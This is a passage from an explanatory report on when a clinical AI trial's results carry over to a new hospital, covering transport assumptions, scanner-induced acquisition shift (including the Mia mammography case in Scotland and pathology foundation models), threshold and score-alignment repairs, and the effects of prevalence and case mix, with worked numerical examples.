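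A reanalysis of the SPRINT blood-pressure trial shows the problem with real data. SPRINT compared a systolic target below 120 with one below 140, and the lower target cut cardiovascular events by about a quarter. Inoue, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Intensive Blood Pressure Control and Living Arrangement on Cardiovascular Outcomes*, split the participants by race and whether they lived alone. Among Black participants who lived with others, the *hazard ratio*, which compares the event rates under the two targets, was 0.53. Among Black participants who lived alone, it was 1.07, which suggests no benefit. When the trial was weighted to represent a population that is 80% Black and in which 60% live alone, the ratio was 0.86, with an interval from 0.63 to 1.17.

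That looks like a much smaller benefit than the trial's, but the evidence for it is weak. Only 143 Black participants had a cardiovascular event, and the interval for those who lived alone ran from 0.66 to 1.73, so the lower target could have helped them substantially. The difference between the two groups also weakened (p = 0.08) when the researchers adjusted for other characteristics. The estimated benefit changed less in an HIV trial. *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* (2025) reports that combination therapy raised two-year event-free survival by 13 percentage points in the trial, and that Lee and colleagues estimated a 10-point increase when they transported the result to a US population.

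### Differences or ratios

The example assumes that the *number* of extra cancers in each density group carries over. A hospital could instead assume that the *ratio* carries over, as in simple extrapolation, but separately for each group. *Learning about treatment effects in a new target population under transportability assumptions* (2022) develops this version for target sites where everyone now receives the trial's control treatment, as is usual at a hospital that hasn't yet bought the tool.

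Choosing whether to carry over ratios or absolute differences can matter more than correcting for density. In the example, detection rose by half in women with dense breasts and by a quarter in the others. Suppose readers at the target site currently find only 3 and 2 cancers per 1,000 in these groups, half the trial's rates. If the ratios carry over, the tool will find 1.5 and 0.5 extra cancers per 1,000, a weighted average of 1.2, compared with 2.4 if the differences carry over. The lower figure is plausible if cancer is half as common at the target site, because there would be fewer missed cancers for the tool to find. But if the rates are low because the readers miss more cancers, the tool may have more to find than it did in the trial, and it isn't safe to assume that either the ratios or the differences will carry over.

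### Has the hospital measured the right things?

*Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* points out that researchers can check overlap by looking at the weights, but they cannot test whether *z* leaves out an effect modifier. They can only measure the strongest known ones. The paper would therefore treat even a well-planned transport analysis as supporting evidence.

Researchers can also adjust for the wrong variable. In a second example, Pearl and Bareinboim suppose that nobody recorded age, so researchers use language skill as a stand-in. Language skills differ between New York and Los Angeles. If this is because the residents' ages differ, the trial's average effect may need correcting. If New Yorkers are the same age but learn languages earlier, the average applies without correction, and weighting by language skill would introduce an error. The available data look the same in both cases,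 so researchers need to know why language skills differ to decide whether to correct the effect.

Breast density could cause this mistake in screening. Radiologists often judge density by eye, and some label more breasts "dense" than others do. If the distribution of breast density is the same at both sites, but readers at the target site call 70% of women dense and the trial's readers called 40% dense, the correct answer is still 1.8. A hospital that applied the formula to the labels would get 2.4. Measuring density with the same software at both sites might reduce the problem, provided the software gives consistent results on both scanners.

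A hospital should also avoid using a variable that the intervention changes, such as recall. The American clinic recalls far more women than Malmö does, but weighting the trial by recall would require the clinic's recall data *with the tool in use*, because the tool influences who gets recalled. A clinic that has never used the tool has no such records.

### A scanner that was not in the trial

Now suppose the target site examines 30% of its women on a scanner that was not used in the trial, and that 70% of the women on each scanner have dense breasts. The trial supports an estimate of 2.4 extra cancers per 1,000 for women on the familiar scanner but provides no result for the new one. Because no trial participant was examined on the new scanner, the weight would be 0.30 divided by zero, and reweighting cannot produce an estimate for these women, however large the trial was.

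The hospital could leave the scanner out of *z*, but only by assuming that the scanner makes no difference to the effect. If it includes the scanner, overlap fails. Degtiar and Rose make the same point about hospital type, warning that researchers cannot adjust for a characteristic that completely separates the trial from the target. Researchers can sometimes fit a curve for a characteristic such as age and extend it slightly beyond the trial's range, but they can't do this for scanner models, which have no natural order.

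What the hospital can do is put limits on the unknown effect. Suppose that on the new scanner the tool could do anything from losing 5 cancers per 1,000 women to finding 5 extra. The average effect for the whole site then lies between

0.70 × 2.4 + 0.30 × (−5) = 0.18

and

0.70 × 2.4 + 0.30 × 5 = 3.18,

or between about 0.2 and 3.2 extra cancers per 1,000 women. This range ignores the statistical uncertainty in the 2.4.

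Limits of ±5 are very cautious at the lower end. With the detection rates assumed earlier, readers at this site would find 5.4 cancers per 1,000 women without the tool, so a loss of 5 would mean missing nearly all of them. If the hospital had good reason to believe the effect on the new scanner was between −1 and +3, the range for the site would narrow to between 1.4 and 2.6. Most of the work is therefore justifying the limits, which requires evidence from outside the trial.

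The share of women on the new scanner matters just as much. With limits of ±5, the site's average could be negative once that share reaches about a third. If the share is 100%, the range is −5 to +5 and the trial result doesn't affect it. This would be true of the American clinic if it used only tomosynthesis machines.

A positive average can also hide harm to the women on the new scanner. If the effect on that scanner were −5, the site would still find slightly more cancers overall, but those women would lose most of the benefit of screening. The hospital could avoid this by using the tool only on the familiar scanner at first. It would then expect to find about 1.7 extra cancers per 1,000 women across the whole site, without having to guess the tool's effect on the new scanner.

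### Is it still the same intervention?

The last assumption is that the intervention is the same in both places, but one treatment can have several versions. The main example in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment* (VanderWeele and Hernan, 2011) is surgery. A trial may assign patients to surgery at random, but each patient gets a particular surgeon, and some surgeons are better than others. VanderWeele and Hernan therefore write a patient's outcome as *Y(a, k)*, where *a* is the treatment and *k* is the version. If the version makes no difference to the outcome, researchers can ignore *k*. Otherwise, the trial's effect is an average over the versions its patients received.

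Suppose one surgeon's operations save 10 lives per 100 patients and another's save 4. If each does half the operations in a trial, the average will be 7. A hospital that employs only the second surgeon should expect 4, even if its patients are identical to the trial's. In *Compound treatments and transportability of causal inference* (2011), Hernán and VanderWeele apply this reasoning to interventions that have many versions, such as "prevention of obesity." The effect in a new population depends on which versions people use there, so it can be unpredictable if nobody knows the versions.

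Reweighting the patients cannot correct for differences in how a treatment is delivered. *Marginalization of Regression-Adjusted Treatment Effects in Indirect Comparisons with Limited Patient-Level Data* (2020) gives the example of a drug tested in two trials, one where every patient got counseling and one where none did. No reweighting of the patients can separate the effect of the counseling from that of the drug.

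The same software connected to a different scanner may or may not count as a new intervention, depending on the definition. If the intervention is "radiologists read with this program at these settings," it is unchanged, and the scanner is an effect modifier that belongs in *z*. Overlap then fails until a trial includes the new scanner. Once a trial has covered both scanners, the formula can combine their results in any proportion.

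If the intervention is the whole chain from the X-ray detector to the score, the new scanner creates a new version of it. The trial then measured the effect of something else, and the hospital needs evidence that the change of version makes no difference. One way to test for this is to compare outputs. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) proposes a trial design called BRIDGE, in which researchers run a new model on the patients of an earlier trial. Where the new model's output agrees with the old one's, the patients would have had comparable care, so the researchers can reuse their data alongside those of newly enrolled patients. By the same logic, if a woman would get the same score on either scanner, the software is doing the same thing on both. (Whether scores do stay the same is a separate, empirical matter.)

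The trial is missing the same number under both definitions, so choosing between them does not solve the problem, but it seems better to treat the scanner as an effect modifier. VanderWeele and Hernan note that some variations, such as the hospital, can be common to both of the treatments being compared. The scanner is also common to both, because radiologists look at its images with or without the tool. A better scanner may help them find more cancers unaided, leaving fewer for the software to add. The benefit could then be smaller even with identical scores, and a hospital that treated the scanner only as part of the AI might not notice. A software update, by contrast, changes only the AI group, so it is natural to call it a new version, and BRIDGE's comparison of outputs suits it well.

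### How often researchers transport effects

Until the late 2000s, according to the tutorial *Transporting*, researchers mostly described in words whether a result applied to another population, or assumed that the effect ratio would be the same there. Formal transport is still rare. Manke-Reimers, Brugger and colleagues searched five databases up to December 2024 and found 64 studies that had transported an effect (*When, why and how are estimated effects transported between populations?*, 2025). Of these, 44 mainly aimed to develop or explain a method. The other 20 addressed a practical question, mostly about medical subjects such as blood pressure, HIV and cancer, and only one of the 20 appeared in 2024.

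Many of the 20 did not explain their assumptions well. Twelve reported no particular method for choosing which characteristics to adjust for, and only seven discussed overlap. Their answers may still be correct, but readers have little information for judging them.

Even fewer studies compared the transported effect with the effect observed at the target. Eleven of the 20 had at least some data on treatments and outcomes there, and six made the comparison. Three of those six calculated how much of the gap between the two places' effects the adjustment had closed. In the density example, if the target's true effect were 2.8, moving the estimate from 1.8 to 2.4 would close 60% of the gap. Studies without outcome data from the target could not make this comparison, and a hospital is in the same position before it adopts a tool.

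None of the 20 studies concerned an AI tool, and no published study appears to have transported the effect of a clinical AI trial to a new site in this way. The nearest example, *Comparing Lung Cancer Screening Strategies in a Nationally Representative US Population*, did not involve AI. It weighted the 51,274 participants of a CT screening trial to represent about 5.7 million Americans, whose median age was 63, compared with 60 in the trial. Such weights can adjust for differences between patients, but not for improvements in CT scanners since the trial enrolled its participants in the early 2000s.

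In *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) recommend using the method for AI, weighting a trial's results to match the patients at the hospital that wants the tool. They advise against it when important effect modifiers are unmeasured, when the hospital lacks data on its patients' characteristics, or when the trial and hospital populations overlap poorly. In *Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research*, a framework for medicines, Adamson, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly call for a feasibility check before the calculation. An international society of drug-safety researchers has endorsed the framework.

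Fosset and colleagues illustrate the proposal with a hypothetical program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The trial takes place in a large hospital with many nurses per patient, and the aim is to estimate how many deaths the program would prevent within 30 days at a community hospital with different patients and routines. Weighting could adjust for differences in age or severity of illness. But if every patient in the trial had plentiful nursing, weighting cannot show what happens when an alert goes off on a thinly staffed ward. Fosset and colleagues would count deaths whatever the differences in workflow. This makes the question precise, but the trial still has no data from thinly staffed wards. By their own rules, the calculation would be inappropriate if staffing changes the program's effect, which is very plausible.

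Few existing AI trials would support adjusting for more than differences between patients, because most of those Han and colleagues reviewed ran at a single center, usually with one set of routines and often with one type of machine.

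## New scanners: when the same patient gets a different score

A hospital can use the same AI software as the trial on the same kind of patients and still get different scores because its machines record those patients differently. This difference in recording is called *acquisition shift*, and a new scanner or new image processing can cause it.

*Causality matters in medical imaging* distinguishes acquisition shift from two other changes. In *annotation shift*, doctors at two sites would label the same image differently. In *manifestation shift*, the disease itself takes a different form in the body. Acquisition shift is probably the easiest of the three to study, because a laboratory can sometimes run the same specimen through two machines and compare the results.

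### From the detector to the recall

A mammography machine sends X-rays through the compressed breast to a detector. The voltage and exposure affect the contrast and grain of the raw image, and the manufacturer's software then adjusts its brightness and sharpness for the radiologist. A change at any of these stages alters pixel statistics such as average brightness or the sharpness of edges. The AI tool calculates its score from the pixels, so the same breast can get a higher or lower score on another machine. If the threshold stays the same, the share of women who score above it changes, and the clinic may recall more or fewer women.

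Many aspects of how an image is taken can change a patient's score. *Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) examines seven, including the machine's version, the voltage, the exposure and the force used to compress the breast.

In pathology, the laboratory is another source of variation between images. Technicians cut tissue into thin sections, stain them so that cells stand out, and scan the glass slides. Laboratories differ in their stains and section thickness, and scanners differ in color response, resolution and compression.

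*The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance* (2024) tested 14 combinations of dataset, task and scanners, and performance fell on the new scanner in 11 of them. The losses were largest for MRI, moderate for X-ray and minimal for CT. One likely reason is that CT scanners express density on a standard scale, while the brightness of an MRI image depends heavily on the machine and its settings.

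### A worked example

Suppose a tool's scores are normally distributed in each group, with a mean of 0 for healthy patients, a mean of 3 for patients with the disease, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. If the tool flags everyone who scores above 2, it flags 2.3% of healthy patients (the false positive rate) and 84% of patients with the disease (the sensitivity).

Now suppose the hospital installs a new scanner that adds 0.5 to every score. This has the same effect as lowering the threshold to 1.5 on the old scanner. The false positive rate rises to 6.7% and sensitivity to 93%.

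Discrimination has not changed, because adding the same number to every score leaves the patients in the same order. The usual measure of discrimination is the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. The AUC is 98% on both scanners, so a hospital that checked only the AUC would not notice that its false alarms had nearly tripled.

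The table shows what happens to 100,000 patients. In the last column, the hospital keeps its old scanner but the disease becomes ten times as common.

| Per 100,000 patients | Old scanner | New scanner | Old scanner, more disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 0.6% | 0.6% | 6% |
| Flagged, with the disease | 505 | 560 | 5,048 |
| Flagged, healthy | 2,261 | 6,641 | 2,139 |
| Share of all patients flagged | 2.8% | 7.2% | 7.2% |

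A manager who sees only that the flagged share has risen from 2.8% to 7.2% cannot tell whether the scanner or an increase in disease caused the rise. If the scanner caused it, the hospital should raise the threshold, because 92% of the flagged patients are healthy. If disease has become more common, the hospital should leave the threshold alone and arrange more follow-up tests, because 70% of the flagged patients are ill.

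The full set of scores contains more information than the flagged share. In this example, the new scanner moves the median score from 0.01 to 0.51, whereas the rise in disease moves it only to 0.08. But that clue depends on the scanner raising every score equally. A scanner that raised only some healthy patients' scores, for instance because it made harmless spots look sharper, could produce a pattern much more like a real rise in disease.

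A shift in the other direction would be more dangerous. If the new scanner subtracted 0.5, sensitivity would fall to 69%, and the tool would flag only 1.0% of patients and miss 90 more cases per 100,000 patients. Staff might welcome the change because fewer flags would mean less work.

### An upgrade in Scotland

Something similar happened when researchers in Aberdeen tested Mia, a program from the London company Kheiron, on past mammograms from 55,916 women screened by a Scottish service between 2016 and 2019. The service used five machines of one model, Hologic's Selenia Dimensions. Kheiron had trained and tested Mia on images from four manufacturers, including Hologic, but nobody had evaluated it on this model.

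At the threshold Kheiron had set in advance, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, whereas the service recalled 5.0%. Mia's discrimination was good, with an AUC of 0.95, so the threshold was the main problem.

Kheiron then used local data to calculate a new threshold, but Mia's recall rate still jumped at four of the machines, on different dates that coincided with upgrades of the machines' own software. At the new threshold, Mia's monthly recall rate was 8–13% before the upgrade and 24–39% after. Mia itself had not changed, and the upgrade had no obvious effect on the radiologists. The first reader's monthly recall rate was 3.8–6.9% before and 2.5–7.9% after.

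Kheiron supplied a separate threshold for each version of the machines' software, 0.27 before the upgrade and 0.43 after. In 45,444 women whose images were not used to set these thresholds, Mia's recall rate fell from 48.3% to 13.0%. Its sensitivity to screen-detected cancers fell from 98.3% to 91.4%, still above the first reader's 86.1%. These results come from a simulation on stored images, so Mia did not cause any real recalls.

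Another evaluation of Mia did not find this. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (2023) tested version 2.0 on 275,900 past screening cases from England and Hungary, using thresholds that Kheiron had set on other patients. The three English centers used machines from Hologic, GE and Siemens. Mia's specificity was between 89.2% and 89.9% at all three, and its sensitivity was between 76.9% and 79.9%. Both were higher in Hungary, where specificity was 96.1% and sensitivity was 85.7%. The researchers attribute this to regional differences, but all the Hungarian images came from a fourth manufacturer, IMS Giotto, so the study cannot separate the effect of the country from that of the machine.

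Together, the two studies suggest that knowing a machine's manufacturer is not enough to tell whether a tool will work on it. Mia's preset thresholds worked at an English center with Hologic equipment but failed in Scotland on a Hologic model that was new to it. A hospital checking whether a tool suits its equipment should ask about the exact model and software version. Both studies used images taken before mid-2020, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it goes wrong with current products.

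### The same slide on several scanners

The cleanest evidence about acquisition shift comes from pathology, because pathologists can scan the same glass slide on several machines without harming anyone. Nobody does this with mammography machines, because it would mean X-raying thousands of women twice.

Early results on new scanners were poor. *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection* (Aubreville, 2021) tested networks that find dividing cells, using images of 200 breast tumors from four scanners. The F1 score, which combines the share of dividing cells found with the share of detections that are correct, averaged 0.683 when the training and test images came from the same scanner and 0.325 when the training images came from a single other scanner.

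Most pathology AI now starts from a *foundation model*, a large network that developers train on many thousands or millions of slides, usually without diagnostic labels. The foundation model converts each small patch of tissue into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. Developers then train a much smaller model to predict something from the embeddings, such as how aggressive a tumor is. With so much varied training data, it seemed possible that the choice of scanner would no longer matter.

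Pathology foundation models can produce different embeddings for the same slide when the scanner changes. Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, scanned 384 breast cancer slides from one Stockholm hospital on five scanners and compared 13 foundation models and one older network. For each slide, they checked whether the closest embedding from another scanner came from the same slide. For one pair of scanners, the match was correct 81.8% of the time with CONCHv1.5 but only 25.8% with Phikon-v2. Matches between two scanners of the same make and model were almost always correct, so rescanning alone does not explain the failures.

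Much as in the worked example, the predicted probabilities shifted with the scanner, while AUCs for tumor grade and three common biomarkers were largely similar. A fixed threshold can therefore give different sensitivity and specificity on different scanners, even with identical slides.

*Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten models and found that their embeddings predicted which hospital a tissue sample came from more accurately than they predicted the type of cancer. Later in 2025, BIFOLD, an AI institute in Berlin, and its partners published PathoROB, a larger test that covers 20 models and about 100,000 patches of tissue from 34 medical centers. The embeddings predicted the hospital with 88–98% accuracy. In one case, a model confidently labeled a clearly malignant patch as normal because the patch came from a hospital that the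 model associated with healthy tissue.

PathoROB's main measure is the *robustness index*. For each patch, researchers find the patches with the most similar embeddings and count two kinds. *SO* is the number that show the same class of tissue but come from another hospital, and *OS* is the number that show another class but come from the same hospital. The index is

*SO / (SO + OS)*

The score is 1 if patches group together only by biology and 0 if they group together only by hospital. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the 20 models scored between 0.463 and 0.877.

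Newer training methods have raised these scores. Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, gave ten models extra training and raised their average index from 0.72 to 0.87. They report that before the extra training, Phikon-v2's embeddings of lymph node images from five Dutch hospitals clustered by hospital and not at all by whether the tissue contained cancer. The three hospitals that used the same scanner model formed a single cluster, which suggests that much of the apparent hospital effect came from the scanner. After the extra training, the embeddings clustered by cancer and hardly at all by hospital, although none of the five hospitals had supplied images for it.

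Filiot and colleagues did not publish their method, but *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes a training method in full. It uses a public collection of 46 human tissue types, stained in 13 ways and scanned on seven scanners. The training pulls together the embeddings of the same spot under different conditions and pushes apart those of different spots. All seven models improved, most of them to an index of about 0.9. The researchers also tested combinations that included a scanner or stain left out of the training. The models picked the matching spot from 256 candidates about 99% of the time when the scanner changed and about 90% when the stain changed.

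These gains are probably slightly overstated, because the researchers used PathoROB scores to decide which version of each model to keep. Calibration also got worse for several models, so a better index does not guarantee more stable probabilities. The index is also crude because, as *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) points out, it counts neighbors without considering how close they are.

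A finished product can still work even if its embedding has a low index. The embedding may reveal the scanner, but the small model that uses it may rely on other parts of the embedding. The hospital signal is most dangerous when it correlates with the diagnosis in the training data, for example because one hospital supplied most of the cancer cases.

Some systems have been quite stable across scanners. *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025) ran the same prostate slides through three scanners and compared the cancer grades the AI models assigned. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, a model built specifically for the task scored 0.956, and two models built on general foundation models scored 0.905 and 0.929. Most slides got the same grade on every scanner, and most disagreements were by a single grade. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner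 variation* reports encouraging robustness in several foundation models on sarcomas, a group of rare cancers. A test like these, run on the finished product, is much more informative for a hospital than the robustness index of the foundation model inside it.

### What each repair assumes

The simplest repair is to set a new threshold, as in Scotland. This works only if the tool still ranks patients well on the new machine, because changing the threshold cannot improve the ranking. It also requires enough local patients with known diagnoses. Kheiron used 200 confirmed cancers to set its first local threshold. The Scottish service detects about eight cancers per 1,000 women screened, so collecting that many takes about 25,000 women, or 16 months of screening. The machines' software may change in that time. The Scottish researchers had so few cancers from after the upgrade that they had to add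 35 more.

*Score alignment* avoids the wait by doing without diagnoses. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, propose the following method:

1. Collect the tool's scores on a reference set from a familiar scanner and on a set of recent patients from the new one.
2. Match the two distributions by rank, so that, for example, the score that 90% of patients fall below on the new scanner becomes the score that 90% fall below on the old one.
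3. Convert every later score from the new scanner in the same way.

In the worked example, this would subtract 0.5 from each score and solve the problem completely.

Roschewitz and colleagues, several of whom worked at Kheiron, tested the method on a simple network whose threshold they had set on Hologic mammograms. They measured performance with *Youden's index*, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. A useless test scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. On IMS Giotto machines, alignment raised the index from 0.30 to 0.65. The index stayed at about 0.60 on Siemens machines and 0.64 on GE machines, but alignment largely restored the intended balance between sensitivity and specificity. About 250 unlabeled cases from the new scanner were enough for alignment. The researchers also simulated an upgrade that sharpened the images, and alignment based on the previous two weeks' patients quickly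 corrected for the change.

A tool with one threshold can flag exactly the same patients whether a hospital uses alignment or sets a new threshold. Alignment has an advantage when people use the whole range of scores. MASAI's procedure, for example, used several cutoffs, and a hospital that moved only one would leave the others wrong.

The method assumes that discrimination is the same on both scanners and that prevalence is roughly the same in both sets of patients. If prevalence differs, alignment can greatly reduce sensitivity. Suppose the scanner in the worked example stays the same but prevalence rises to 6%. Alignment would correct for the extra high scores as if the scanner had caused them, forcing the flagged share back down to 2.8%. The effective threshold would rise from 2 to about 3.1, and sensitivity would fall from 84% to 45%. Roschewitz and colleagues warn against automatic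 alignment when the cause of a change is unclear. If a hospital knows its prevalence, it can choose a reference set with the same prevalence.

The same group later worked on finding the cause. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, compare the tool's scores and a separate, general-purpose network's summaries of the images with those from a reference set. If either has changed, they estimate the new prevalence and resample the reference set to match it. If the images still differ after that, something other than prevalence has changed.

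Changes in the mix of scanners were much easier to detect from the images than from the scores alone. In tests on American mammograms, with a tool that judged breast density rather than cancer, comparing scores alone detected only 25% of these changes with 250 examinations at a time. Comparing image summaries detected at least 80%, provided the network that made them had some training. The full procedure correctly identified scanner changes 89% of the time on average, with about 500 X-rays or eye photographs, or 250 mammography examinations. When the scanner mix and the prevalence changed together in mammography, it was right 79% of the time with 1,000 images.

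The procedure cannot distinguish a new scanner from a new kind of patient, because both change the images. This may not matter much for a new scanner, which the hospital usually knows about, but the hospital may not know about a software upgrade. In Scotland, the researchers found the upgrade only by looking at the technical data stored with each image.

*Image harmonization* corrects the image before the tool scores it. Laboratories can adjust the colors of a scanned slide digitally, or calibrate the scanner itself against a reference slide with measured colors, as in *Physical Color Calibration of Digital Pathology Scanners*. This approach assumes that the correction addresses the differences that matter. Adjusting color does not recover detail that a scanner failed to record, and it can remove color differences that matter for the diagnosis. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* reports that the PathoROB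 researchers combined color correction with a statistical correction of the embeddings and still could not eliminate the drop in performance between hospitals.

*Varied training data* makes the tool less sensitive to the scanner. In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) use images of the same tissue from several scanners to train a model for a particular task. This assumes that the next scanner will differ from the training scanners in ways the data already cover. Results on scanners left out of training are encouraging, but training Mia on data from four manufacturers did not prevent its failure in Scotland. Evidence is mixed on whether more data or larger models help. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* cites a correlation of 0.69 between the amount of training data and robustness, while Thiringer and colleagues found no simple relationship between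 robustness and either the amount of data or model size. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) found that medium-sized pathology models were at least as resilient as larger ones.

### Is it the same intervention with a new threshold?

Most of these repairs change the tool or its settings, so a hospital that makes one might be using a different version of the treatment from the one the trial tested. Leaving the settings alone does not guarantee the same treatment either.

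Suppose the hospital recalls everyone the tool flags. It could match the trial by keeping the same threshold, or by adjusting the threshold to keep the same recall rate. The table applies both policies to the worked example, in which the tool had a sensitivity of 84% and a false-positive rate of 2.3% in the trial.

| Difference from the trial | Threshold kept at 2 | Recall rate kept at 2.8% |
|---|---|---|
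| New scanner | 93% sensitivity, 6.7% false positives | 84% sensitivity, 2.3% false positives |
| Prevalence of 6% | 84% sensitivity, 2.3% false positives | 45% sensitivity, 0.1% false positives |
| Both | 93% sensitivity, 6.7% false positives | 45% sensitivity, 0.1% false positives |

Keeping the trial's threshold is right if only the prevalence differs, and keeping its recall rate is right if only the scanner differs. If both differ, neither policy reproduces the trial. The hospital would then need a threshold of 2.5, which would recall 7.2% of patients. To find that threshold, it would need diagnoses or a reliable estimate of prevalence.

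The threshold of 2 has no medical meaning of its own. It mattered in the trial because it determined which patients were selected. A hospital can therefore preserve the intervention by resetting the threshold to select the same kinds of patients, which is closer to the trial than keeping the threshold at 2 and selecting different ones. MASAI's design fits this view to some extent, because its researchers wanted each of Transpara's ten scores to cover about a tenth of examinations.

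The harm from an uncorrected shift also depends on what the score triggers. If a new scanner raised the share of MASAI's examinations that got a second reader from 7.2% to 20% and nothing else changed, AI would cut reading work by about 38% instead of 44%. Radiologists would still decide whom to recall, so the immediate harm would be much smaller than in a clinic that recalled every flagged woman. But radiologists who saw many more high scores on healthy women might eventually stop taking high scores seriously.

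Sometimes no threshold will reproduce both the trial's sensitivity and its false positive rate. Suppose the new scanner blurs small tumors, so that the average score of patients with the disease drops from 3 to 2.5 while healthy patients score as before. The AUC falls only from 98% to 96%. But if the hospital keeps the false positive rate at 2.3%, sensitivity falls to 69%, and if it lowers the threshold to restore 84% sensitivity, the false positive rate rises to 6.7%. Either choice might be reasonable, but the hospital would need further evidence to claim the trial's result for it.

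A threshold that restores both rates may still flag different patients. A tool could flag 84% of cancers on both scanners but find more of the obvious ones and fewer of the subtle ones on the new scanner. Radiologists already find most of the obvious ones, so the tool would help less even though its accuracy looked unchanged. Comparing results for the same patients on both machines would reveal this, as the prostate study did for slides. For mammography, a hospital could instead check whether the tool still flags cancers that its own readers missed. In Scotland, Mia with its new thresholds flagged 47 of 138 interval cancers, which suggests it could still help find cancers that the radiologists missed.

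Regulators also restrict what a hospital may change. Roschewitz and colleagues note that approved medical devices are strictly controlled, and that adjusting them automatically raises particular concerns. Some regulators accept a *change protocol*, in which the manufacturer agrees in advance what may change and how people will oversee the changes. A trial could similarly test a rule for setting the threshold at each site instead of testing a single threshold. Resetting the threshold on a new scanner would then be part of the tested intervention, but a trial that used only one type of scanner would still not show how well the rule works on others.

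## New patients: changes in case mix and prevalence

A hospital can have the same machines as a trial and still examine different patients. The disease may be more or less common there, or it may take other forms, such as smaller tumors. The hospital may also examine a different group of people, such as women who have found a lump rather than women who come for routine screening, in which case both the healthy and the sick patients differ from those in the trial.

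Changes in case mix and prevalence tend to occur together. For example, a clinic for women with lumps has more cancer, larger tumors and more healthy women with cysts. It is still useful to separate these changes, because a hospital can correct for a change in prevalence with simple arithmetic, but new forms of disease or a different group of patients can change the tool's accuracy.

### When the disease is more common

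Suppose an AI tool has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity in two populations. Prevalence is 0.6% in one, slightly lower than in MASAI, and 3% in the other.

| Per 1,000 patients | Prevalence 0.6% | Prevalence 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 6 | 30 |
| Flagged, with the disease | 4.8 | 24 |
| Flagged, healthy | 49.7 | 48.5 |
| Share of flags that are right | 9% | 33% |
| Extra cases found if sensitivity rises by 10 points | 0.6 | 3 |

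Nearly everyone is healthy in both populations, so the number of false alarms hardly differs. But where the disease is five times as common, the tool finds five times as many cases, so a flagged patient is much more likely to have the disease.

The last row matters most for transport. Suppose a trial in the low-prevalence population found that the tool raised sensitivity from 70% to 80%, or 0.6 extra cases per 1,000 patients. The same improvement would find 3 extra cases per 1,000 where prevalence is 3%. A hospital there that copied the trial's figure would underestimate the benefit fivefold, and a low-prevalence hospital that copied a figure from a high-prevalence trial would overestimate it fivefold. Here the ratio carries over, because detection rises by a seventh in both places, but the difference in cases found per 1,000 changes with prevalence.

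If the tool also lowers specificity by one point, it causes about 10 extra false alarms per 1,000 patients in either population, so this harm does not grow with prevalence as the benefit does. That is 17 false alarms for each extra case detected at a prevalence of 0.6%, but only 3 at a prevalence of 3%. A tool whose benefits clearly outweighed its harms in the trial could do more harm than good at a hospital where the disease is rare. For this reason, *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes*, a paper on tuberculosis testing, recommends weighing the benefits and risks of each threshold separately for high-prevalence and low-prevalence settings.

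A predicted probability also goes wrong when prevalence changes. Suppose the tool is well calibrated at a prevalence of 0.6% and gives a woman a 10% chance of cancer. Her odds were 0.6 to 99.4 before the mammogram and 10 to 90 after it, so the image multiplied them by about 18. At a prevalence of 3%, her odds would start at 3 to 97 and the same image would raise her probability of cancer to about 36%, but the tool would still give 10%. A hospital that knows both prevalences can correct every prediction, in this example by multiplying the predicted odds by about 5.

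### Predicting an effect or a cause

That correction works because a tumor looks the same on a mammogram no matter how many other women have one. Many clinical models predict in the other direction, from causes, such as age and cholesterol, to the chance of a future effect, such as a heart attack. According to *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2025), the direction of prediction determines whether discrimination or calibration carries over to new patients.

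He defines a change in case mix as a change in how common the *causes* are, while the process that turns causes into effects stays the same. That gives three situations:

| | Causal | Anti-causal | Confounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model predicts | An effect from its causes | A cause from its effects | One effect of a shared cause from another |
| Example | Survival from age | Pneumonia from temperature | Lung cancer from yellow fingers |
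| What differs between sites | The features | The outcome | The shared cause |
| Calibration | Preserved | Changes | Changes |
| Discrimination | Changes | Preserved | Changes |

Diagnosis is often anti-causal, meaning that the disease causes the features used to predict it, whereas prognosis is often causal, meaning that the features influence the outcome. In such a diagnostic task, a higher prevalence means that more patients have the disease, but the distribution of scores within the diseased and non-diseased groups stays the same. Sensitivity is calculated only from patients with the disease and specificity only from those without it, so neither changes, and nor does the AUC. All three depend on *P(X | Y)*, the distribution of the features *X* among people with a given outcome *Y*.

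Calibration depends on *P(Y | X)*, the chance of the outcome among people with given features. A diabetes clinic sees more high-risk patients than a family doctor does, but if a 60-year-old with diabetes has the same risk of a heart attack in both places, a model that gives the right probability for every kind of patient will still do so at the clinic. Van Amsterdam's proof requires every kind of patient at the clinic to have appeared in the original data, which is the overlap condition again. It also requires the model to be right for each kind of patient, because if it is right only on average, the new mix may include more of the patients for whom it is wrong.

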